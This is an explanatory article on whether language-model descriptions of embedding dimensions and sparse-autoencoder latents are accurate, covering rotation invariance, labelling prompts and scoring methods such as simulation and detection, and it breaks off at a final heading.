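# Can language models' descriptions of embedding dimensions be trusted? Methods and tests

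## What an embedding dimension is and what a true description of it would say

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a trained model assigns to an item so that related items get similar vectors. The item may be a sentence, a film, a customer or a place. Search engines compare embeddings to find documents close in meaning to a query, recommender systems compare them to match people with things they might like, and analysts use them to sort collections of text too large to read.

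Each number in the list is a dimension. Training sets all the dimensions together, and nobody decides in advance what each one should stand for. After training, researchers therefore ask a language model to read texts on which a dimension takes high values and write a short description, or label, such as "legal language" or "life at sea". These labels usually read well, but it is harder to establish whether they are true, partly because some dimensions have no meaning of their own for a label to describe.

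### How a computer compares two vectors

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentences "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" as an illustration. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector. The simplest way to compare the vectors is the dot product, which multiplies the first number in one vector by the first number in the other, does the same for each later pair, and adds the results.

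$$a \cdot b = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_kb_k$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, $\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a||b|}$. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The two singing sentences in the example score 0.76. The shared scene raises the score, and the different number of men lowers it. An ordinary embedding model would give only the total score. This model's score can be broken down because its makers trained separate blocks of its dimensions to match separate aspects of meaning.

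Films can be embedded in the same way. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) describes the standard method, which starts with a large table of which users watched which films. Training finds a short vector for every user and every film so that the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector predicts the matching entry in the table. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with a comedy at (1, 0), a war film at (0, 1) and a viewer at (0.9, 0.2). The viewer's predicted interest is 0.9 for the comedy and 0.2 for the war film. In this example, the obvious label for the first dimension, "comedy", is correct.

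### Why a single coordinate may mean nothing

Now rotate every vector by 45 degrees, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $\left(\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}, \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\right)$.

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| War film | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| War comedy | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Viewer | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.49, 0.78) |

The dot product of the comedy and the war film is still 0 (0.5 − 0.5), and the viewer's predicted interest in them is still 0.9 and 0.2. Every recommendation stays the same, so a user of the system could not notice any change. But the first coordinate now measures comedy minus war, and the war comedy now scores 0 on it instead of 1, so the label "comedy" has become false. Comedy still has a direction in the space, meaning a weighted combination of coordinates along which an item can score high or low, but that direction no longer coincides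 with an axis.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation is a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$, so $(Ra)\cdot(Rb) = a^\top R^\top R\, b = a \cdot b$ for any pair of vectors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* that if the training objective depends on the vectors only through pairwise dot products or distances, every rotation of a best solution is equally good. This applies to most contrastive learning, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. In their illustration, the small photographs that scored highest on a single dimension of a standard contrastive model included both deer and aeroplanes.

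In *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, Zhao and Li (2026) prove that vectors compared by cosine are determined except for an arbitrary rotation, and conclude that the individual coordinates "carry no intrinsic meaning". They also tested this in CLIP, a type of model that embeds images and captions in one shared space. For pairs of separately trained CLIP models, they fitted simple concept detectors to the coordinates of one model and applied them to the other. The transfer score was 0.28. It rose to 0.92 after they fitted a single rotation between the two spaces, so the models had learned much the same thing on different axes.

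Zhao and Li, however, first reduced each embedding to 32 principal dimensions, so the coordinates that failed to transfer were not the models' original ones. The theorem also concerns only what the objective leaves open, so a particular trained model could still end up with some readable coordinates because of other aspects of its training. But anyone who labels a raw coordinate needs some evidence that it has a meaning to describe.

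Steck and colleagues found that coordinates can also be rescaled under one common training objective. Multiplying the first coordinate of every film by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged, but raises the cosine between the comedy and the war comedy from 0.71 to 0.95. They also derive an extreme case in which each item is similar only to itself. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the fault lies with the training rather than the cosine, and proves that holding vectors to unit length during training removes the rescaling. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone labelling coordinates, because Zhao and Li's rotations apply to unit-length vectors. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes more generally that analysis should give priority to quantities that stay the same under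 such changes of coordinates, which excludes the value of a single raw coordinate.

### What ties a meaning to an axis

Several design choices remove the freedom to rotate the axes. One is a sparsity penalty, which adds the absolute values of the coordinates to the quantity that training minimises. The comedy at (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, which rises to 1.41 when rotation moves it to (0.71, 0.71). Training therefore favours the original axes over the rotated ones.

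A function applied to each coordinate separately has a similar effect. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It would turn the rotated war film from (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), and the film's dot product with the comedy would rise from 0 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues added ReLU to the end of a contrastive image model. About 90% of the dimensions became zero for any given image, and the images active on a dimension belonged to the same class more often. However, in one case 86 of the 512 dimensions were inactive on every image. Zhao and Li add that non-negative vectors cannot represent opposites. In their synthetic test, which included opposites, requiring non-negative vectors raised the fitting error from 0.0004 to 4.25.

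Training can also put the dimensions in order. Kusupati and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, train a model so that the first $m$ numbers of each vector work as an embedding by themselves, for several values of $m$. Google's Gemini Embedding and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding both use this method, according to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026). *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) reports that in ordinary retrieval models of this kind, the length of the prefix tracks depth in a hierarchy of concepts. It tested this in three encoders, with shuffled and reversed dimensions as controls. But only the prefix as a whole has this meaning. If training uses the first 64 and the first 128 numbers, rotating numbers 65 to 128 among themselves doesn't change a dot product at either length, so number 70 is no easier to label than it would be without this training.

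The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and choose better axes afterwards, which also count as dimensions. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses independent component analysis, which looks for axes whose values are statistically independent of one another. Cosine similarity then becomes a sum of products, one per axis, and each product shows how much of that axis's meaning two items share. Zhao and Li use whitening, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and fixes their scale. They interpreted one whitened axis of CLIP as separating animals from flowers and fruit, another as picking out vehicles, and another as picking out food. In a test on 49 classes of photograph, six whitened axes explained 90% of the variance in whether a class was natural or man-made, against 48% for six ordinary principal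 axes.

### Several concepts in one dimension

No rotation of the axes can give every concept its own dimension when there are more concepts than dimensions. If we add horror films to the two-dimensional example and space the three genres evenly around a circle, comedy could be at (1, 0), war at (−0.5, 0.87) and horror at (−0.5, −0.87). War and horror then have the same first coordinate. An embedding with a thousand dimensions has the same problem, because texts differ in far more than a thousand ways. A single dimension responds to several unrelated concepts, so a label that names only one of them is incomplete at best.

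The usual remedy is to re-express the vector with more dimensions, of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to do this. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common form. An encoder $f$ turns the vector $h$, with $d$ numbers, into a vector $z$ with $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. A decoder, consisting of a matrix $D$ and an offset $b$, turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

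$$z = f(h), \qquad \hat h = b + Dz, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty $\Omega$, often the sum of the absolute values in $z$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. Each of the $m$ numbers in $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $D$ is the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction.

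In the three-genre example, suppose the encoder takes the dot product of a film with each genre direction and sets negative results to zero. The comedy gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), which becomes (1, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the comedy direction by 1 and returns the film exactly. Each genre now has its own latent, although the original space has only two axes. This works because each film has only one genre. If a film is halfway between war and horror, the decoder returns it at half its correct length, which is one reason the method needs inputs in which few concepts occur together.

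Researchers usually label latents because the penalty and the zeroing step fix the latents' axes, and because a latent that is zero on most texts leaves a definite set of texts to describe. A raw coordinate is non-zero on nearly every text. Most of this work is on activations, the vectors inside a language model while it processes text, but the same formula applies to embeddings.

The loss contains no term for meaning, however. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovering the true underlying structure as a separate question from achieving low loss. They cite a synthetic experiment with 128 known features, in which an SAE that kept 20 active latents per input recovered 98.4% of the features, while one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4%. With real data, nobody knows the right number of active latents. Two further defects, splitting and absorption, matter for labels. Splitting spreads one concept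 over several latents. In absorption, a specialised latent activates in place of a broader one on some inputs, so a latent for animals might stay at zero on texts about dogs because a dog latent already covers them. The label "animals" would then be sensible but wrong for texts about dogs.

### Three claims that a description can make

"This dimension is about war" can mean at least two things. It may be a claim about inputs, meaning that texts about war raise the dimension's value and other texts do not. It may also be a claim about effects, meaning that changing the value changes what the larger system does, for instance by moving war films up a viewer's list. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes in the same way between information that a model encodes and information that it uses. The first claim can be checked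 by collecting new texts and looking at their values, but checking the second requires altering the dimension and watching the output.

A description that predicts when a unit is active may not describe what the unit causes. Huang and colleagues tested labels for neurons (single units) in the language model GPT-2 XL. The labels predicted activity moderately well, but the researchers found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the labels implied. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) described features inside language models, writing some descriptions from inputs and others from outputs. They scored the descriptions on both activity and causal effect, and got the best results by combining the two kinds.

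Keeping the claims apart is especially important for embeddings because many coordinates are dispensable. A label can be right about which texts raise a coordinate even if removing that coordinate would barely affect the system. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* cites a finding that removing up to half the dimensions at random does only minor harm to retrieval and classification. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) reports that cutting gte-Qwen2's embeddings to 128 dimensions, 3.6% of the original, lowered classification scores by about 0.8 points. The older E5-large lost about 13 points at the same size, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

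A third kind of claim describes a whole vector, such as "this embedding represents a sad film set in wartime France." This can be true even if no single dimension has a meaning. *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (Simhi and Markovitch, 2022) describes a text's vector by its cosine similarity to the vectors of named Wikipedia categories. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the closest categories are "viruses", "disease outbreaks" and "virus taxonomy". Rotating the embedding space doesn't change cosine similarities, so it doesn't change the description. Other researchers train language models to read the vector directly and describe it in words. A test of either kind of description has to check whether it distinguishes the vector from others, or contains enough information to rebuild it. Checking which texts raise dimension 212 doesn't test this.

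### Plausible, faithful, and how to count the errors

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation of a model's decision plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reasons. They argue that asking people whether an explanation looks good measures only plausibility, and that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any short explanation of a complicated model leaves something out. For embeddings, the natural counterpart of a faithful explanation is a description that is true of the dimension or vector it describes.

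The distinction between plausible and faithful descriptions is pressing for language models because they are so good at producing plausible ones. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that the models' training produces fluent, human-sounding explanations with no guarantee of faithfulness. They were writing about models that explain their own answers, but a model that labels another model's dimensions has had the same kind of training.

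Simhi and Markovitch describe a thought experiment in which each dimension is labeled with a random English word. Anyone can read the labels, and a classifier trained on the renamed dimensions always agrees with the original classifier, because only the names have changed. Yet the labels contain no information about the embedding. So neither readability nor unchanged performance is evidence that a label is true.

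For claims about inputs, Huang and colleagues turn faithfulness into something one can count. They read a label as the claim that a dimension is active on all and only the inputs that fit the label. Let $E$ be the test inputs that fit the label and $A$ the test inputs on which the dimension is active. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

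Low precision means the label covers inputs on which the dimension is inactive. Low recall means the dimension is active on inputs the label doesn't cover. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high.

Huang and colleagues applied this to 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL neurons, all from the small group with the best scores under the original evaluation. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. These are neurons inside a language model, so the figures may not hold for embeddings. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original scores, which is more worrying than the averages because it means that a better original score did not indicate a more accurate label.

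Their explanation uses the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The neuron responds to only one of the two years, so the label's precision is 0.5 if the test gives both years equal weight. But if one text in a thousand contains "2001", a sample of five random texts will include one about 0.5% of the time, and the label will look perfect the other 99.5%. To find the error, one has to search for texts that fit the label.

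Reporting only precision or only recall is a mistake for the same reason. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) deliberately corrupted concept labels, by removing correct examples or adding incorrect ones, and checked whether each score fell. In the image-model settings with published figures for both, recall fell in at least 95% of cases when examples were missing and never when there were extra ones. Precision fell in nearly all cases with extra examples but in fewer than half of those with missing ones. F1 usually fell in both cases, though in one setting it fell only 57% of the time when examples were missing.

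Both measures also require the analyst to define "active". For a latent that is zero on most texts, any value above zero can count as active. A raw coordinate has no natural cut-off, so a label's precision and recall will depend on the threshold the analyst chooses.

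## How a language model writes a label from example texts

The usual way to label a dimension is to show a language model some texts on which the dimension takes high values and ask what they have in common. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and most later methods are variations on this one.

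*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the original procedure, developed by OpenAI. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL (a token is a word or a piece of one) and recorded every neuron's value on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest values, listed each token with its value, and gave the list to GPT-4, which wrote a short description.

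Most of these labels were poor. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on a test of how well they predicted the neuron's values. OpenAI suggested that some neurons respond to many unrelated concepts, or to a concept that people have no word for. It also warned that even a high-scoring label describes only a correlation and could predict very badly on texts unlike those used to write it.

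### One invented latent in the pipeline

Suppose an SAE trained on a text-embedding model's vectors has a latent, number 4071, that is active when a text says something scheduled is delayed or cancelled. The analyst doesn't know this. She has 100,000 short texts that she collected from travel news sites in January. She embeds each text, passes the vector through the SAE's encoder and stores the value of every latent.

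Latent 4071 is above zero on 400 of the texts. Its values range from 6 to 9 on the 100 texts about cancelled flights and from 1 to 5 on the 300 about late trains and ferries. The analyst puts some of the 400 active texts into a prompt, perhaps with some of the 99,600 inactive ones, and asks the explainer what distinguishes the active texts. She stores the answer as the label for latent 4071. Anyone who uses the latent afterwards will probably see only that label.

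Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a current version of this procedure in a toolkit for analysing collections of text. To make their embeddings, they run a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, on each document and use an SAE with 65,536 latents to re-express the model's activation at each token. Each latent's value for the document is the highest value it reaches at any token. They reuse 61,521 existing labels and write new ones when they need better descriptions.

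To write a new label, the explainer reads ten documents on which the latent is active and ten on which it is not. Double angle brackets mark every token with a value above zero. The explainer must also read the words before the marked tokens, since the latent may be responding to a pattern that started earlier. It must find the "most specific and concise property" present in the first group and absent from the second, and avoid giving a list of properties if it can. It returns a short label and a one-sentence description.

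An embedding model that outputs one vector per text has no token values to mark. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) labels latents of such models by giving the explainer whole texts, each with the latent's value for that text. The explainer lists every topic the active texts share, then rules out those that also occur in inactive texts. Without marked tokens, the explainer has more properties to choose from, so good results with marked tokens may not carry over to embeddings.

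The layout of the prompt seems to matter mainly for weaker explainers. Lee and colleagues replaced the original list of tokens and values with the plain text followed by its high-scoring tokens, which shortened the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. Five of the researchers then rated labels out of 5 without knowing which prompt each came from. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average rating was 3.49 for the old layout and 4.31 for the new one. With GPT-4, the ratings were 4.37 and 4.40, a difference within the margin of error.

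### Five wrong labels for latent 4071

All of the labels below are sensible descriptions of texts that the analyst might have shown the explainer.

| Label | Error | Text that exposes it | Value of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Travel" | Too broad | A guide to Lisbon | 0 |
| "Journeys disrupted by snow" | Too narrow | A flight cancelled because of a strike | 7 |
| "Cancelled flights" | True only of the highest values | A late ferry | 2 |
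| "Apologies to passengers" | Names a correlated property | An apology for a cold meal | 0 |
| "Delayed or cancelled journeys" | True only of this corpus | A postponed trial | 3 |

Every text in the corpus is about travel, so the model can label a dimension "travel" if the prompt contains no inactive texts. A few inactive texts would be enough to rule that label out, because they are about travel too.

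The label "Journeys disrupted by snow" can result from an unlucky sample. If snow caused four fifths of the disruption in the January corpus, ten active texts drawn at random will all mention snow about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). With forty texts, the chance is about one in 7,500. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show the explainer forty examples, but each is only 32 tokens long, and they expect to miss features that depend on longer passages. They put the cost of labelling a million features this way at $200.

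Labels for real dimensions have the same problems. EleutherAI, a research group that published an open-source labelling pipeline in 2024, gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

The instructions can also make a label broader or narrower. *DLM-Scope* (2026) shows its explainer only active texts, ranked from strongest to weakest, and instructs it, "Try not to be overly specific". Jiang and colleagues give the opposite instruction. The same latent could therefore get a broader label from one pipeline than from the other because their prompts differ. In a survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report that labels are highly sensitive to both the prompt and the choice of explainer.

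### Top examples or the whole range

A language model shown only the highest-scoring texts writes the label "Cancelled flights", because the top hundred texts are all about flights. If the analyst instead draws ten texts at random from the 400, the chance that all ten are about flights is about one in a million.

The evidence mostly favours the wider sample. EleutherAI compared labels written from the top ten, twenty or forty examples with labels written from random active examples and from mixtures of the two. For latents of GPT-2, labels from the top examples alone were narrower and scored worse. However, the test examples also came from the whole range, and EleutherAI acknowledges that scores should rise when the examples used to write labels are sampled the same way as those used to test them.

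In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) give a reason not to label a neuron from its top inputs alone, and it applies however the test is sampled. They found that the highest range of a neuron's values accounts for only a very small part of its causal effect. Inputs with lower values are often very different from the top ones, and the top ones alone aren't enough to predict them reliably. Oikarinen and Weng also cite findings that labels based on the highest values are easy to manipulate.

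Paulo and colleagues found that drawing examples evenly from each tenth of the activation range sometimes gave labels too broad to be useful. EleutherAI notes that weak activations tend to be less related to what the latent is about, so some low-scoring texts are probably noise. If the label has to fit the noise as well, the explainer will write something as broad as "Travel". Showing each text's value, as Paulo and colleagues do, at least lets the explainer give the weak examples less weight.

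These results are for neurons and latents inside language models. Choosing examples is harder for a raw coordinate of an embedding, because its lowest values may be as meaningful as its highest. One of Zhao and Li's whitened axes separates animals from flowers and fruit. Its top examples would give it the label "animals", which leaves out the flowers and fruit at the other end.

### Random or near-miss negatives

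The label "apologies to passengers" is harder to rule out. Nearly every report of a delay quotes an apology, so the label fits almost all the active texts. As with the label "years 2000 and 2001", a small random sample will rarely include a text that would reveal the error, here an apology for something other than a delay.

The remedy is to look for inactive texts that resemble the active ones. EleutherAI calls random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision" and tried taking counterexamples from neighbouring latents, whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity to that of the latent under study. A neighbour of latent 4071 might respond to complaints about airlines, and its examples would include the complaint about the cold meal. But some of those complaints would also be about delays, so the analyst has to check that 4071 is inactive on each text. EleutherAI had not fully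 dealt with this overlap. It used neighbours to score labels and left their use in writing labels to future work.

Another approach is to write a label and then try to refute it. The OpenAI team asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its label, measured the neuron's values on them and had GPT-4 revise the label, which raised the scores. In the example, the explainer could write an apology unrelated to a delay. If the latent stays at zero, the explainer could drop the apology from the label. This seems the most promising way to separate correlated properties because it doesn't require the corpus to contain the right text.

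### One concept or several

If latent 4071 were also active on knitting patterns, an explainer that had to name a single property might write "practical information for the public". That label would cover both groups of active texts, but also many texts on which the latent is inactive. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that this happens often, because existing methods force one description on neurons that respond to several distinct patterns. It uses several language-model agents and repeatedly revises the descriptions after checking them against the neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts.

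Both are more realistic for a raw coordinate than a single label, but a list of concepts can also hide a failure, because ten concepts can fit any ten texts, one each. An analyst who allows several concepts therefore needs to penalise each extra one, or keep only those that also fit active texts the explainer has not seen.

### What the corpus leaves out

Every late or cancelled thing in the travel corpus is a journey, so no examples from it can show that the label "Delayed or cancelled journeys" is wrong. The error appears only when someone applies the label to court reports.

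The corpus also determines which latents can get a label. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the latents were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 1% and 15%. Jiang and colleagues relabelled all their latents using general text and chat logs, and search improved on collections that resembled those texts.

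Feldhus and Kopf list the source corpora for 16 studies, from general web text to physics papers. Researchers should therefore store each label with the name of its corpus and, when they move to a different kind of text, relabel at least the latents that matter for the result.

### Labels from effects and from directions

Some methods avoid example texts altogether. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a feature by the words it makes a language model more likely to produce. The cheaper of its two methods takes the feature's direction $v$ and computes

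$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step just before it. The explainer sees the 50 tokens with the highest scores in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest. The other method raises the feature's value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

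In one case, the example texts suggested competition in business and finance, while the output tokens suggested war. Together they pointed to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have done alone.

Labels from example texts and labels from the two output methods also did better on different tests. In one test, a judge model had to pick which of three sets of generated text came from raising the described feature, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 latents, the judge picked correctly 49% of the time with labels from example texts, and 56.5% and 55% with labels from the two output methods. On a test of which inputs activate a neuron in Llama 3.1, labels from example texts succeeded 86% of the time, and labels from the output methods 71% and 74%. Neuronpedia, a public website of labels, has combined both kinds of evidence since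 May 2025 by adding the tokens a feature most promotes to its version of the original OpenAI prompt.

An embedding model doesn't produce words, so neither output method applies to it directly. The nearest equivalent would be to raise latent 4071 in the vector of a search query and show the explainer which documents move up the ranking. The resulting label would describe the latent's effect on search, which may be what the analyst wants to know.

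It is also possible to give the explainer the direction itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) inserts the vector into the explainer's input in the place where a token would normally go. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add a latent's decoder direction to the activations of a language model partway through its layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v$$

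Here $h$ is the activation at one position in a fixed prompt, $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations at the positions where the direction is added, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Meng and colleagues then train the later layers to write the latent's label. The trained model can label a new latent without a corpus or examples.

Explainers on Neuronpedia had written the training labels from top-scoring texts. A language model judged whether the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's. With 48,000 training labels and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, they agreed for 56% of 1,000 test latents from across the SAE. With the smallest version, at a late layer, they agreed for about 7%.

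Meng and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid superficial labels based on what example texts have in common. The results don't support that yet, because the model learned from such labels. They removed unreliable labels before training, but the filter compared each label with the same top-scoring texts, so "Cancelled flights" would pass. They acknowledge that agreement with these references doesn't establish that a label is correct. They also tested only language models, so the agreement may not hold for directions in an embedding model.

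### When the examples share nothing

In one explanation on Neuronpedia, the tokens with the highest values were "itt", "of", "to", "Q", "Sho" and "Pak". In its reasoning, the explainer wrote that the tokens the neuron promoted were also very diverse. Its proposed explanation was that the neuron detects "beginnings of common phrases, names, or specific grammatical structures", a description that fits a large share of all English text.

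An explainer can nearly always find a property that its example texts share. Suppose it can think of 10,000 independent properties, each true of half of all texts. The chance that ten random texts all have a given property is 1 in 1,024, so about ten of the properties will fit by accident. Requiring ten inactive texts to lack the property reduces the expected number to about 0.01. But if the explainer overlooks up to two exceptions among the twenty texts, the expected number rises to about 2. Real properties are neither independent nor equally common, but the example shows why a label that fits its own examples is weak evidence, even when the prompt includes inactive texts.

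The prompts are also written as if there is always a pattern to find. Jiang and colleagues require an answer with exactly the fields they specify, and none is for "no clear pattern". *DLM-Scope* asks for a one-sentence summary and gives no option to decline. Asking the model to reason more may not help. When EleutherAI had Llama 3 70B reason step by step, the model tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

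Some pipelines deal with bad labels later. When Jiang and colleagues have a language model summarise many labelled latents, they tell it that some descriptions are inaccurate and that it should disregard those that don't match the marked tokens. Paulo and colleagues expect a latent with no simple meaning to receive a label anyway, and rely on a poor score to show that the label is bad.

An analyst could easily give the explainer an explicit option to abstain, but "no clear pattern" would describe the examples and might not be true of the dimension. EleutherAI describes a latent that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer correctly wrote that the words before them had nothing in common. When it was then given the tokens the latent promoted, including "her", "she" and "herself", it revised its explanation. To judge how informative an abstention is, an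 analyst would also have to give the explainer sets of randomly drawn texts and count how often it abstains.

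## Testing whether a label predicts the dimension's values on new texts

A label may fit the texts it was based on by chance, so the next test uses texts the explainer has never seen. A second language model, the scorer, reads the label and the new texts, but not the dimension's values, and guesses the value for each text. The closer the guesses are to the real values, the higher the label's score. There are several such scores, and a label can do well on one and badly on another.

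### Simulation

OpenAI scored its labels for GPT-2 XL by simulation. GPT-4 read a label and an excerpt and predicted the neuron's value on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $p_i$ and the actual values $v_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}}$$

It is 1 when the predictions and the values lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

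An embedding model gives one value per text, so the scorer would predict one number for each. For example, the scorer might test the label "Cancelled flights" on eight new travel texts for latent 4071, the invented latent that responds to anything delayed or cancelled.

| Text | Value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Flight cancelled because of snow | 8 | 10 |
| Flight cancelled because of a strike | 7 | 10 |
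| Late train | 3 | 0 |
| Late ferry | 2 | 0 |
| Four texts about other things | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.94 even though the label misses half the active texts, because the largest values dominate the sum and the label is right about those. If it were scored only on which texts were active, the label would get six out of eight.

OpenAI said a score of 0.8 meant that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". Paulo and colleagues explain that researchers usually run simulation on a mixture of random texts and the texts with the highest activations. They say this gives steadier scores from few texts but introduces a bias by giving extra weight to the top texts. EleutherAI adds that simulation scores broad labels too highly. In its example, a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but a scorer given the broad label "the word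 stop" can still reach a high correlation.

### Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat a label as a classifier that separates texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. A latent is zero on nearly every text, so they argue that knowing whether it is active captures most of the variation in its values.

In the detection test, the scorer is given the label and five shuffled texts at a time, and marks each text 1 if it predicts that the text activates the latent and 0 if not. In the main experiments, each latent had 100 active texts, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 inactive ones. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5.

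Fuzzing is the same test at the token level. Each text has some tokens marked. In some texts these are the tokens on which the latent is active, and in others they are different tokens. The scorer classifies each text by whether all the marked tokens fit the label.

Embedding scoring replaces the language model with a small embedding model. The label is embedded as a search query and compared with the embedding of each text by cosine similarity. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen active text is more similar to the label than a randomly chosen inactive one. Paulo and colleagues also tried a surprisal score, which measures how much the label helps a language model predict the wording of the active texts.

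These tests cost much less than simulation. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' cost estimates for 100 texts per latent. The first four rows assume Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | $676 |
| Detection | $588 |
| Embedding | about $50 |

The form of simulation that uses less compute also needs the model's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of the leading closed models don't release.

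For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing, 0.74 on detection and about 0.68 on embedding scoring. Labels for an SAE of Llama 3.1 8B scored higher, at 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection. Labels for Gemma's neurons scored much lower, with medians of 0.62 on fuzzing and 0.59 on detection even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token. All of these units are inside language models, but a raw embedding coordinate is more like a neuron than a latent, so the neuron scores may better indicate how its label would score.

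Paulo and colleagues also checked whether the scores rank labels in the same order. They computed rank correlations over 800 labels.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.73 | | |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens, while detection and embedding scoring depend on finding the right texts. One latent's label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match the label to "is needed" when those words were marked, but without the marks the label was little help, because such verbs appear in many kinds of sentences. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a web address but not identify which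 part of it activated the latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

That advice is harder to follow for an embedding model that gives one vector per text. Such a model has no token values, so fuzzing is impossible, and the high fuzzing scores in the literature are a poor guide to what to expect. Embedding scoring works, but it uses one embedding model to check a label for another. If both models place apologies close to delays, the label "Apologies to passengers" will score well on latent 4071 because of an error they share. For a raw coordinate, detection also depends on where the analyst sets the cut-off. Predicting a value for each text and correlating the predictions with the actual values avoids that choice.

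All of these scores depend on the scorer as well as the label. On the same labels, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B. A difference of 0.06 between scores in two papers could therefore come from the scorer alone.

### The first scores for text embeddings

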